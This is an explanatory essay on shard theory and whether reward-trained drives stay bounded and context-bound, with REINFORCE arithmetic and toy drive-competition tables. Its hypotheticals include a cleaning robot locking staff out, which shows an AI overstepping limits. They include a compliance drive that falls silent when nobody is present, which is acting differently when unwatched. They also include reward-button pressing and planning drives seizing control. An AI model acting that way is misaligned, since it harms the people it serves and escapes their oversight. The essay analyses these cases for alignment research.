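# Whether the drives an AI learns from reward stay bounded and tied to context

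## How reward shapes a network, and the question about its drives

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring procedure assigns a number, called the reward, to what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker, and AI companies now also use it to train language models as assistants and programmers.

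Such training gives a network drives, which are learned influences that push decisions toward some kind of result, such as a clean floor or a passed test. Shard theory, which AI safety researchers set out in 2022, describes the trained network as having a collection of drives rather than one objective. In this theory, each drive is context-activated, meaning that it influences decisions only in situations resembling those in which reward built it up. The drives might also be bounded, in that none would seek ever more of its object in every situation, however much that interfered with the others. Researchers dispute whether drives stay like this once a system can plan, and the dispute starts from the arithmetic of how reward changes a network.

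### The update

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines a policy as a mapping from perceived states of the environment to the actions taken in them. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network that receives a description of the situation and returns a probability for each available action. The network's weights, a long list of numbers, determine what output each input produces, and training consists of adjusting them.

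One of the simplest rules for changing them comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named it REINFORCE. In current notation it reads:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action the network took, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change to them. $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gave to that action in that situation. $\nabla_\theta$ is a gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the logarithm of the probability would rise if that weight increased slightly, so moving the weights along the gradient makes the action more probable. The reward is $r$, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average of past rewards. The step size $\alpha$ is a positive number that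 scales each update.

An action that earned more than the baseline becomes more likely in that situation, and one that earned less becomes less likely. Williams proved that, with one step size for all weights, the average of these updates points in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The baseline affects how noisy the individual updates are, and so how fast the network learns, but Sutton and Barto show that it doesn't change their average.

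Reward enters this rule as a multiplier on a weight change. The trained policy computes its probabilities from $s$ and $\theta$, without using $r$. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximize total reward, which fairly describes the problem the algorithm is meant to solve. But we can't tell from the equation alone whether the trained network represents reward or pursues it, because the update strengthens whatever in the weights made the rewarded action more likely.

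### One reward, two situations

Take a policy with two actions, left and right. For each action the network computes a score, called a logit and written $H$, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{H_\text{left}}}{e^{H_\text{left}} + e^{H_\text{right}}}$$

In situation A both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The network happens to go left and receives a reward of 1. Let the step size be 0.5 and the baseline 0. For a softmax policy the gradient works out to $1-\pi$ for the logit of the action taken and $-\pi$ for the logit of the other action, which gives:

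$$\Delta H_\text{left} = 0.5 \times 1 \times (1 - 0.5) = +0.25$$

$$\Delta H_\text{right} = -0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 = -0.25$$

The gap between the logits is now 0.5, and the probability of going left in A has risen to about 62%.

The effect on another situation, B, depends on how the network represents A and B. In the simplest case, the network describes each situation by a list of features and computes each logit as a weighted sum of those features, using the same weights in every situation. Williams's rule for units of this kind changes each weight in proportion to the strength of the feature it multiplies, so the weight on an absent feature doesn't change. If A and B share no features, every weight that changed in A is multiplied by zero in B, and the probability of going left in B stays at 50%. If they overlap by 0.4, on a scale where a situation's overlap with itself is 1, the logits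 in B move 0.4 times as far as those in A, to +0.10 and −0.10. The probability of going left in B then rises to about 55%, although the network has never acted there.

To see what it takes to undo this, suppose the network later goes right in B and receives a reward of 1 for it.

| Probability of going left | A, no overlap | B, no overlap | A, overlap 0.4 | B, overlap 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
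| After a reward for left in A | 62% | 50% | 62% | 55% |
| After a reward for right in B | 62% | 38% | 57% | 41% |

The learned tendency is tied to context because the update changes only the weights that were in use at the time. It also spreads, because other situations use some of the same weights. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a set of lecture slides by Albrecht and Herrmann (2024), notes that when a system has far fewer parameters than situations, changing one parameter may change the value estimates for many states and actions. The last row of the table matters most for a system in use. Training in B pulled B away from A and somewhat weakened the habit in A. A situation that never came up in training gets no such correction, so any tendency that spread to it remains.

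The push on the chosen logit contains the factor $1-\pi$, so it shrinks as the action becomes more probable, from 0.25 at a probability of 50% to 0.005 at 99%. Reinforcement therefore nearly stops once a habit is fixed. This limits how strongly the policy favours an action in a given situation, but it isn't evidence that drives are bounded, because it has no bearing on how much of an object a drive will seek when it can get more.

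The toy case also makes the spread look easier to predict than it is in a deep network, because its features are fixed and its overlap is given. A deep network learns its own features, so overlaps change during training, and two situations that look different to a person may overlap heavily inside the network. For a very small update, the overlap still has an exact counterpart, the inner product of the gradients of the logits in the two situations, but nobody can work it out from a description of the situations.

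### Credit and proxies

Reward often arrives long after the decisions that earned it, so the learner has to decide how much each one contributed. This is called the credit assignment problem. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) gives the example of a cook who tastes a dish only after finishing the recipe, and then has to work out which step spoiled it.

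Williams's method for such cases adds up the gradients from every step of an episode and multiplies the sum by the single reward at the end. It therefore reinforces every action in a successful episode, including the useless ones. Over many episodes, the effects on a useless action roughly cancel, because it appears in failures about as often as in successes. Anything that regularly accompanied reward stays reinforced, whether or not the designers cared about it.

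A feature that merely accompanies reward is called a proxy. For example, a cleaning robot might learn to drop rubbish into bins in an office where every bin is green. The features "bin" and "green" are both present whenever reward arrives, so training adjusts the weights on both in the same way. If the two features are equally strong and nothing else differs, a green post with no bin in sight will then produce half the response that a green bin does. Nothing in the training record distinguishes a drive toward bins from a drive toward green objects, so the robot's designers may not find out which one they have built until it works in a building with grey bins.

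### Prediction and planning

The policies above respond to the current situation, but many systems can also predict. Sutton and Barto define a model as anything that allows inferences about how the environment will behave, and planning as any way of choosing a course of action by considering possible future situations before experiencing them. An agent's world model is the part that predicts, including the results of the agent's own actions. Its planner is the process that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results.

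Planning may let a drive affect behaviour outside the context in which it was learned. In a purely reactive robot, a drive to collect rubbish can affect behaviour only where the features of rubbish are present. A robot with a world model can stand in an empty corridor and predict that the lift leads to a floor full of waste paper, so the features of rubbish are present in its prediction. If the drive responds to predicted situations as it does to perceived ones, it can steer the robot in a place that resembles nothing in its training. How far drives respond to predictions has to be found by experiment, because it can't be worked out from the update rule alone.

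A planner also needs some way to stop comparing plans. A maximizer picks the option that scores highest on one fixed objective. A satisficer (the economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s) accepts any option that is good enough. For example, a satisficer whose threshold is 95% of the floor clean will accept an ordinary plan that reaches 96%. A maximizer scored on floor cleaning keeps searching, and if locking the staff out of the building would yield 99.9%, it prefers that plan unless something else in its objective counts against it.

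### Older models of a mind in parts

The idea that a mind consists of many competing parts is much older than shard theory. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described intelligence as the product of many small agents, none of them intelligent alone. In his example of a child playing with blocks, one agent builds towers and another knocks them down. The longer the two conflict, the weaker the agent above them becomes against its rivals, and the child goes off to eat or sleep. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney argued in 1999 that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the vertebrate brain, act as a central selector. Other regions send them competing requests for action, and the basal ganglia, which inhibit movement by default, release the strongest request. In a lamprey, the request to flee grows stronger when a predator is near. Brains may also divide up the reward. Subramanian and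 colleagues describe an experiment in which flashes of strobe light taught songbirds to avoid a place but didn't affect their song, while bursts of noise changed their song but didn't affect their choice of place. REINFORCE sends the same number to every unit in the network, so any separation between the drives must come from the features.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an "option" as a policy together with a set of states in which it may start and a rule for when it ends. Their option for opening a door is available only where there is a door. A higher-level policy chooses among the options, and a planner can interrupt one midway when its predictions favour switching. In a designed system like this, a person can write the boundary by hand, whereas the boundary in the toy example above was soft and a by-product of feature overlap. Daw, Niv and Dayan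 (2005) modelled animal behaviour as a competition between a habitual controller, which stores how much reward actions have brought in the past, and a planning controller, which searches through predicted outcomes. They proposed that control goes to whichever has the less uncertain estimate. This accounts for a well-known result in rats that press a lever for food. When experimenters make the food unattractive, moderately trained rats press less, while heavily trained rats often keep pressing. So on this model, an ability to plan doesn't automatically displace habit. The model is weaker evidence about drives than it appears, however, because both controllers estimate the value of the same rewards, whereas drives with different objects could conflict over what the planner should pursue.

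### Three possible outcomes

Suppose the cleaning robot has a good world model, a capable planner, and three drives: to collect rubbish, comply with the staff, and keep its battery charged. Its drives could develop in three ways.

The robot's drives could stay local and limit one another. The drive to comply would make the robot less likely to choose plans that lock people out, the battery drive would cut long trips short, and each would have the most influence in the situations that formed it. Alternatively, one drive could dominate. If the drive to collect rubbish guides the planner more than the others do, the robot might arrange things so that the staff rarely get to object. The drives could also merge into one goal, a fixed set of trade-offs among rubbish, compliance and charge that the robot applies everywhere. Coherence arguments, which hold that an agent with conflicting drives wastes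 resources by its own standards, are relevant to this last possibility.

The outcome may or may not be extreme, whether one drive wins or several merge. A winning drive may be bounded, so a robot that is left caring only about rubbish might stop when the building is clean enough. If the drives merge, a lot depends on the mathematical form of the merged goal. Suppose the robot has 100 hours to divide between clearing rubbish and helping staff, and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the value of each activity grows in proportion to the hours spent on it, a maximizer puts all 100 hours into rubbish. If the value grows with the logarithm of the hours, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before, the best division is 60 and 40. This is balanced, but the robot would still always prefer to have more hours to divide. Only if the value of each activity levels off, say at 40 hours, does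 the robot have no use for more than 80 hours in total.

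## The shard account of 2022 and why its drives would be bounded

Williams's update rule leaves open whether a network trained on reward will come to pursue reward. In July 2022, Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" that by default it won't. He and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, built on that essay in September when they set out shard theory. They proposed that what a trained agent pursues depends on a collection of drives, each formed around whatever the agent was doing when reward arrived.

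### Reward as the cause of drives

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward over doing the task when it can't have both. A cleaning robot of this kind would press its own reward button and leave the rubbish on the floor. This definition depends only on the agent's choices, so a network could be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward.

His case against expecting such robots follows the order of events in training. Suppose a trainer presses a button to give reward each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at those moments deal with rubbish, gripping and bins, so the update strengthens them. Later the robot's world model may improve until it includes the fact that pressing the button delivers reward. But the robot will act on that knowledge only if one of its drives responds to it, and its drives respond to rubbish.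 Those drives may even discourage pressing the button. Each press would make further presses more likely, and a robot that only pressed the button would collect no rubbish, so a robot that foresaw this would avoid pressing it.

The usual objection is that training selects for whatever gets the most reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for any proxy that always accompanies reward, such as red things in a maze where only the exit is red. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things.

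So we can't tell from selection alone which drive an agent will learn, but selection doesn't rule out a drive toward reward. Turner acknowledges that varied training may favour such a drive. If an agent learns both to run mazes and to write sonnets, a drive toward red things won't help with the sonnets, but a tendency to work out what earns reward helps with both. As the number of tasks grows, fewer proxies work for all of them. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who condensed shard theory into nine theses in December 2022, thinks this is a good reason to expect sophisticated systems to behave much like reward optimizers.

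Textbook theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms end up with a policy that maximizes reward, but Turner argues that the guarantee depends on conditions no real agent meets. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. If a drug on the other side of the world yields enormous reward, its value spreads back through the table until the agent sets off to get it. But a real robot can't try every available action without soon destroying itself, and if it never tries the drug, it never receives the update that would make it seek the drug.

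Turner later limited the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO, which adjust the policy directly without using a world model. He excluded AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans across all computable environments to maximize reward. In 2025 he conceded that language models may already have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

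Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and essayist, objected that the claim fails even with this restriction, because a model-free method can produce a network that does its own learning and planning. His example is a machine with two levers, where only the left one gives a reward at first. A simple network trained with REINFORCE to choose a lever, with no input, learns to pull the left one. If someone swaps the levers after training, it keeps pulling left. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can instead be trained on a machine whose levers swap from time to time, with its past rewards as input. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen.

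In effect, the recurrent network has learned to estimate the probability that the levers have swapped. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, and the network starts with a 2% estimate that they have just swapped. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.7/0.3. Four failures in a row raise the probability to about 38%, and a fifth raises it to about 59%, which makes the other lever the better choice.

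Gwern's example shows that model-free training can produce a network that tracks reward and adapts to it. It is harder to tell whether such a network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the levers involve no task apart from collecting reward. AlphaZero, a program that chooses Go moves by searching for those with the best predicted chance of winning, presents the same difficulty. Some readers of Turner's essay count it as optimizing reward, but in Go the win and the reward are the same event. To settle the matter, someone would have to give a trained agent a choice between completing its task and collecting reward.

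### A baby learns to find juice

Turner and Pope based their positive account on people, whose values they see as context-activated drives. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates this with friendship. Seeing a friend smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

The account rests on three assumptions that Turner and Pope make about the brain. The first is that the cortex starts out locally random, so most of its circuits are learned rather than genetically fixed. The second is that the brain does self-supervised learning, improving its world model by predicting its own inputs and correcting the errors. The third is that it does reinforcement learning, with reward coming from fairly simple circuits that the genome specifies. The genome can therefore make the taste of sugar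 rewarding, but it cannot directly make a baby want juice, because the concept of juice has yet to form and will form somewhat differently in each brain.

The baby's first drive toward juice is hardly more than a reflex. The baby grabs a pouch that happens to be in front of it and drinks, and the sugar triggers reward. The reward strengthens the computations that were active, which amount to a rule for grabbing and drinking when a pouch is in view. At this stage, the drive is inactive when the pouch is out of sight.

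Meanwhile, the baby builds a world model through self-supervised learning and comes to represent the room as containing juice behind it. One day it happens to turn round and sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex. Reward now also strengthens turning round when the world model places juice behind the baby. After many such episodes, the drive responds to where the model places the juice, not only to what the baby can see.

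Reward can also teach the baby to plan. The baby can already predict the effects of its movements, so reward can strengthen a rule such as "if this movement is predicted to bring a pouch into view, make it". By now the baby has other drives too, and they conflict. A baby that turns toward the juice, then toward a friendly adult, then back toward the juice gets neither, so training favours some process that settles on one plan and sticks to it.

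Turner and Pope describe this process as bidding. When the juice shard is active, it pushes in ways that have previously made plans leading to juice more likely, and perhaps also pushes against plans without juice. The lamprey's basal ganglia similarly select the strongest request, but shards bid on whole plans. In Chan's example, if calling up a memory of drinking juice has tended to produce plans that ended in juice, reward will strengthen the habit of calling it up. Without that history, the shard is no more likely to call up the memory than to do anything else.

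The juice story describes a single drive, but one reward can start many. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, suggests that the brain might assign credit by a crude rule that strengthens everything that was active in the last 30 seconds but not just before then. If a baby cries, an adult brings a red lollipop closer, and the baby reaches for it and tastes sugar, this rule strengthens the crying, the response to red discs and the reaching all together. Random twitches gain little over many rewards, like the useless actions in Williams's method. But Udell expects every proxy to keep some influence on behaviour if the baby can represent it and it brings in even slightly more reward.

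If he is right, trainers can easily give an agent the drive they want but will struggle to give it only that one. But the 30-second rule is an illustration, not a measurement of what brains do. Gradient-based training assigns credit far more precisely, so experiments are needed to find out how many proxies survive in a neural network.

### Neither one goal nor a committee

In his first thesis, Chan contrasts shard theory with the standard economic model, in which an agent maximizes a utility function that ranks all outcomes. A baby with separate drives toward juice and toward adults may switch back and forth between them, which looks irrational if we assume a single ranking. The switching makes sense if the active drive changes with what the baby sees.

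Most shards are much simpler than the subagents other theorists propose, which each have their own utility function. Turner and Pope estimated that a typical shard is an optimizer only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. It can be inactive most of the time, and it doesn't plan, since the planner belongs to the whole agent. This matters for boundedness because a committee of full agents could include several that each want as much as possible of something.

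Chan's second and fourth theses are about what the drives aim at. In shard theory, most drives attach to concepts in the world model, such as juice, and few attach to raw sensations or to reward. Many researchers already accepted that a trained agent might not pursue its reward. Turner and Pope made the stronger claim that what the agent pursues will usually differ so much from its reward that "maximizes reward" is a poor description of it. Chan borrows a comparison from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and considers the older description to be like Newtonian mechanics, wrong in important cases but good enough for most purposes.

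The shard account differs less from its two rivals than it first appears. Kaj Sotala, who had written about subagents in the human mind, pointed out that his own model already included habitual parts that mostly carry out reinforced strategies and send competing bids to a selector. Udell regards shards as what a utility function looks like in an agent too small to store one, with each shard supplying a term. He expects shards that negotiated perfectly to behave much like a single agent maximizing the combined function. Since Udell was working within the shard programme, readers can't assume that an agent made of shards will never act like an agent with one goal.

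### Why the drives might be bounded

Turner concluded that researchers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize. On his account, nothing in the trained agent maximizes it, so a reward function only has to produce good drives. That advice is sound only if the drives don't push toward extremes.

Context is one limit on a drive. A drive that formed around juice pouches has no influence when the baby neither sees nor predicts anything resembling them. Most of life doesn't activate the drive, so it won't lead the baby to spend its whole life securing more juice. The update rule gives this limited support, since it changes only the weights in use at the time.

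But in the juice story, the contexts that activate the drive get wider. By the end, the baby responds to juice it can't see, and a better world model would let it respond to juice in another town or from next year's harvest. Knowing that a drive is inactive also doesn't tell us what the agent will do instead. Udell imagines capable shards agreeing on a common policy that serves each of them in its own contexts. He describes what this policy does everywhere else as completely undetermined, so it might or might not be harmless.

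Competition between bids is a second source of restraint. Suppose the cleaning robot's planner adds up the bids from its three drives to choose between an ordinary cleaning round and a plan to lock the staff out and clean without interruption.

| Drive | Bid on the ordinary round | Bid on locking the staff out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect rubbish | +6 | +9 |
| Comply with staff | +1 | −8 |
| Keep battery charged | −1 | −2 |
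| Total | +6 | −1 |

The drive to comply blocks the extreme plan, even though the drive to collect rubbish favours it. However, this works only while the drive to comply is active. Suppose it formed around people giving instructions, and the robot plans at night in an empty building. The drive to comply would then be inactive, and without its row the totals are +5 for the ordinary round and +7 for locking the doors. Context-dependence was supposed to limit each drive, but here it removes the check on the drive to collect rubbish.

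Increasing the number of buildings can also defeat the check. If the rubbish and battery bids grow in proportion to the number of buildings while the compliance bids stay at +1 and −8, the ordinary plan still wins with four buildings, by 21 to 20, but with five, locking everyone out wins by 27 to 26. Competing bids therefore restrain an agent reliably only if the bids for a harmful plan level off, or if the bids against it grow as well. Turner and Pope didn't specify which of these happens, and Chan notes that the theory leaves open the form of the bids, their weights and how the planner combines them.

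Human behaviour provides some evidence for this kind of restraint. Udell points out that most people know heroin would be intensely rewarding but avoid it because they foresee that a new drive toward it would leave their other concerns neglected. He gives the same explanation for why someone might turn down a place at a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more egotistical. His example of a drinker is less reassuring, because the drinker's other drives keep him away from bars, but the drive to drink takes over once a drink is in front of him. In these cases the other drives act in advance, by controlling which situations the person enters, and they may fail once the strong drive is active.

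The remaining argument concerns how an agent searches for plans. An agent could be designed to find whatever plan its internal evaluator rates highest. The evaluator will make mistakes, and searching for the highest rating favors plans that it overrates. If all the plans are equally good and the ratings contain random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated of 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5 on average, and the top-rated of 1,000 by about 3.2. A powerful search could find a plan that is rated highly only because the evaluator is wrong about it.

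In the shard account, the juice shard helps determine which plans come to mind and which ones the planner develops further. The baby is looking for juice, not for plans that make its juice shard respond strongly. A drive tied to juice in the world model would not favor a plan to stare at pictures of juice until the shard misfires, because that plan leads to no juice.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on models of the brain, helped clarify the scope of this argument. An agent can have one part that proposes plans and another that grades them, as Byrnes thinks the human brain does, without having high grades as its goal. Turner confirmed that he was objecting only to agents whose goal is to get a high grade from the grader.

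This is a good reason to doubt that trained agents will set out to deceive their own drives, but it offers much less protection against ordinary error. Any planner that compares options by learned bids will tend to pick options on which the bids are mistaken, and the tendency grows with the number of options. The risk is small for a person considering three plans for the evening, but a machine that compares a million plans is much closer to the agent with the internal evaluator, even if none of its drives is about evaluations.

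### What counts as a shard

All of these arguments refer to drives being active or inactive, but nobody had a general method for telling which were active. Chan found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards, and he admitted he wouldn't know how to find one in himself. He recommended that the theory's supporters produce a formal model, even a toy one, and look for shards in small trained networks. Without a way to identify shards, someone can explain any behaviour after the fact by supposing that a suitable shard was active, which makes the claim that drives stay in their contexts very hard to refute.

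When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, a proponent of the theory replied that its assumptions were the best target. Evidence that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning, for example, would be enough to discount the reasoning. The proponent said individual shards are hard to test because they depend so sensitively on a person's history of rewards. That is a fair answer for a theory of human values, but it is less satisfactory for AI, where researchers can record every reward and inspect every weight. Turner himself went on to experiment on a maze-solving network.

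Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that there was a theory to test. He thought the shard account mostly restated what many machine-learning researchers already assume about neural networks, that they are "just a set of heuristics". He also thought its supporters were so keen to reject the single-utility model that they neglected the most interesting question, how simple heuristics combine into parts that pursue goals. He would have preferred an account closer to Minsky's society of agents, with more goal-directed parts higher up the hierarchy.

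Turner replied that "a set of heuristics" usually suggests a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas he meant rules that interlock and build on one another until they amount to intelligence. The juice story does describe such a process, so Ngo's charge that nothing was added seems too strong. But Turner agreed that the account had a substantial gap, and said he had got stuck before he could move beyond the introductory material. Another critic placed the gap between reflexes like "if a diamond is near, go to it" and the later shards, which negotiate like rational agents.

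The case for boundedness weakens as reflexes develop into drives that can plan. A reflex is bounded because it can't do much, which is little reason to expect a planning drive to be bounded too. Chan lists the claim that planning drives will eventually take control as one of shard theory's own theses.

### Whether the human case fits the theory

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller disputes shard theory's assumption that the cortex starts out random. He reads the theory as a version of the "blank slate", the view that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience. He cites a meta-analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. It found an average heritability of 0.49, which means that genetic differences accounted for about half the variation between people. Political values are about 40%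 heritable. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, whereas Miller takes shard theory to imply that genetic influence should fade after birth.

Pope replied that he already expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Genes can shape the reward circuits, which differ between people and keep operating throughout life. Byrnes made the same point in a comment on Miller's essay, using the example of Alice, whose innate reward function makes her receptive to authoritarian ideas. Her disposition doesn't show while she is a sheltered child who never meets such ideas, but by adulthood she has met them and liked them. On this view, heritability should rise with age as people find the ways of life that suit their reward functions.

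Byrnes said "locally" random because the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate, while the fine connections have to be learned. An engineer similarly decides which layers of a network connect before training starts. He noted that people have roughly 25,000 genes but 100 trillion synapses. Pope had drawn a similar conclusion from the size of the genome, but Turner questioned the inference because a short program can generate far more data than it contains.

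These replies explain the heritability figures fairly well, since a learned drive can be heritable if the rewards behind it are. But they require the innate reward circuits to do more. Turner and Pope called those circuits crude, but Byrnes wouldn't. He guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes.

A person who has eaten enough usually stops. One explanation is that food becomes less rewarding to someone who is full, so the brain learns to want it in moderation. Evolution would then have built the limit into the reward, and learning would only have copied it. This possibility weakens the use of people as evidence for bounded drives, because an AI's reward may have no such limit to copy. A cleaning robot, for example, might earn the same reward for its thousandth piece of rubbish as for its first.

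## Whether a drive that plans would crowd out the others

Chan's fifth thesis is that "agentic shards will seize power". An agentic shard, or planning drive, pursues a specific goal strategically in every context, whereas other shards may be little more than reflexes. Chan was summarizing other people's theory and warned that he was probably getting parts of it wrong. But Udell had made a similar prediction four months earlier in *Shard Theory*, where he expected planning drives to "completely route around" simpler drives that conflicted with them. So the prediction that planning drives will take control came from within the shard programme as well as from its critics. If the prediction is right, the balance among many local drives that limit one another is only an early stage in an agent's development.

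### How a drive loses its supply of reward

Suppose a person has a reflex to buy candy in a candy store and a planning drive toward good health. On the walk home, the person's world model predicts that the shorter street leads past the store and that the person will go in. The health drive makes the person less inclined to take that street. The candy drive doesn't affect the choice, because no candy is in view and a reflex doesn't respond to predicted candy. The person takes the longer street and eats no candy, so no reward strengthens the candy drive. If the person gets other rewards that evening, the health drive grows. In Chan's other example, a drive to get work done steers him away from video games and toward writing for an AI safety forum.

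The health drive wins because it acts earlier, even though it might well lose to the candy drive if the two competed directly inside the store.

A planning drive could also displace simpler drives without steering around them. *RL training processes create actors, not graders* speculates that a competent planner might unlearn its old heuristics. Suppose the cleaning robot learned early on to follow the walls so that it wouldn't get lost. Once it can plan a route, following the walls wastes time and reduces its reward, so training weakens the habit. The agent would end up caring about fewer things, and a small change in any of them could have an enormous effect on its behaviour. Such unlearning is plausible for habits that were only a means to reward, but less so for a drive that doesn't reduce reward in training, since the updates wouldn't favour weakening it.

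### Two drives in a softmax

Chan illustrates crowding out with a toy model. Each drive has a logit, and the agent follows a drive's advice with the probability that a softmax assigns to it. Reward keeps raising the planning drive's logit, while the other drive never earns any and stays where it was. Chan gives no numbers, so let the health drive and the candy drive both start at 0, and let the health drive gain 0.1 per episode. After $n$ episodes, the probability of following the candy drive is:

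$$P(\text{candy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.1n}}$$

This falls from 50% at the start to about 12% after 20 episodes and 0.7% after 50, because the competing drive grows stronger while the strength of the candy drive stays the same.

Other assumptions give quite different results.

| Assumption | Candy drive's share after 20 episodes | After 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the health drive gains | 12% | 0.7% |
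| In one episode out of five, the candy drive gains 0.1 instead | 23% | 5% |
| Both drives gain 0.1 in every episode | 50% | 50% |
| Only the health drive earns reward, and the updates shrink as in Williams's rule | 21% | 10% |
| The health drive is inactive in the store (share inside the store) | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the person can't always avoid the store and eats candy there one day in five. The candy drive still loses influence, but more slowly. It would prevail if such days made up more than half of all days. If the person enters the store but the health drive prevails there, the candy drive gets no reward and the original figures still apply. So a drive that plans can crowd out a rival without avoiding the situations that trigger the rival, as long as it prevails in them.

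If both drives lead to the same reward, neither crowds out the other. Under Williams's rule, this remains true on average even if each drive is strengthened only when the agent follows it. The agent follows the stronger drive more often, but each update strengthens it less, and the two effects cancel. The planning drive would therefore crowd out the other only if it kept leading to more reward, which trainers who control the rewards could prevent.

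The constant gain of 0.1 also makes the decline look too fast, since updates under Williams's rule shrink as a choice becomes more probable. If we set the step size so that the first rewarded episode widens the gap by 0.1, the candy drive takes about 500 rewarded episodes to fall to 1%, compared with 46 in the original version. It still declines, but there is far more time for something else to happen.

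The most important change to Chan's toy model is to let the health drive be inactive in the store. The model gives each drive one logit for all situations, although the central idea of shard theory is that context determines which drives are active. If only the candy drive is active in the store, it controls what the person does there, even if it has little influence elsewhere. Avoiding the store doesn't weaken the candy drive, since an update changes only the weights in use at the time. Unless the store shares features with places the person does go, the drive will still be at full strength years later.

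Something else has to weaken the drive for candy. The person could face the candy and earn reward for leaving it alone, which would lower the probability of eating it next time. *Broad Picture of Human Values*, an essay that builds on shard theory, claims that a drive will weaken and die out if other drives overrule it too often. The update rule supports this when the drive is overruled in the presence of candy. Chan suggests that regularization, a family of methods that keep a network simple, may speed up the loss. For example, if each update shrinks unused weights by 0.1%, a neglected drive keeps 37% of its strength after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. But the weights shrink this way only during training, so a drive that is still strong when training ends stays strong.

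Udell's drinker stays out of bars but gives in once he has a drink in front of him, so he seems to avoid the temptation without weakening his urge to drink. Similarly, an AI whose planning drive controls its behavior in nearly every situation could still have another drive, and its designers might not discover that drive until the AI met the situation that activates it.

### When drives veto a future rival

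In Udell's other examples, drives use the same kind of foresight to stop a rival from taking over. The student who turns down the prestigious law school already has an egotistical drive that the school would repeatedly reward, so the student's other drives reject the offer "while they still have a veto". People who refuse heroin are blocking a drive that doesn't exist yet.

So foresight can concentrate control or keep it divided, depending on how many drives can plan. If only the health drive can, it can starve all the others. If several can, each can oppose plans that would let another grow too strong. Udell models such drives as negotiating, because they share one body and all have to live with what it does, but he includes only drives that are capable of planning. The cleaning robot's drive to comply with staff would be left out if it were still a reflex triggered by instructions. A designer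 who relies on drives to block each other's plans has to make sure that the drive they care about learns to plan at least as early as its rivals.

Peli Grietzer, who later studied a maze-solving network with Turner, argued that a veto can form without complicated reflection. He imagines a man who studies mathematics every evening and knows little about drugs. One evening someone gives him ketamine, and he takes it before studying. The studying goes terribly, but he enjoys himself, so reward strengthens the habit of taking ketamine before mathematics. His world model also learns from the evening and now predicts that ketamine ruins his studying. His drive toward mathematics is already strong and responds to that prediction, so he ends up less inclined to take the drug, even though reward directly reinforced taking it.

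Whether the veto lasts depends on its strength. Suppose each rewarded evening adds 0.25 to the ketamine habit's logit, the drive toward mathematics subtracts a constant 2, and abstaining has a logit of 0. After the first evening, he has about a 15% chance of taking ketamine on any given night. Each lapse raises that chance, which takes about 28 evenings on average to reach 50%. If the drive toward mathematics subtracts 6 instead, reaching 50% takes almost four years on average. A strong veto therefore gives lasting protection against an occasional lapse, while a moderate one only delays the habit's takeover. Grietzer expected a habit that reward had strengthened only once to be unable to overcome an established drive, but in this example that is true only if the veto is strong.

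Grietzer proposed a test in a video game that rewards an agent for jumping high. Once the agent has learned to jump, the experimenter adds green potions that make its jumps lower but multiply its reward, so that drinking them increases its total reward. He tentatively guessed that the agent would try the potions and then avoid them, because it would already have a drive against anything that reduces its jumping. He acknowledged that the reward might reinforce drinking before this drive could stop it. He also suggested red potions, which improve jumping but lower the reward, and wondered whether they would lead the agent to form a representation of reward. When a reader asked about the result, he hadn't run the experiment but hoped to try something like it that year.

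To veto a plan, a drive must also respond to the right prediction. Turner imagines an atheist who is dating a religious man and has developed drives to please him. Her other drives would block a plan to convert in order to please him. She starts going to his church because it seems respectful and interesting, is rewarded for going, and eventually converts. In Turner's account, the drives to please her partner were behind the plan all along and hid its purpose from the others. A reader objected that all her drives consult the same world model, so if one responds to the prediction that she will convert, the drive against converting should too. Turner guessed that some planning is unconscious and that its predictions don't reach every drive. Another reader thought she had no hidden plan and took a series of small steps, each acceptable to all her drives. The veto fails under either explanation,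 but the second doesn't require any drive to plan to evade it.

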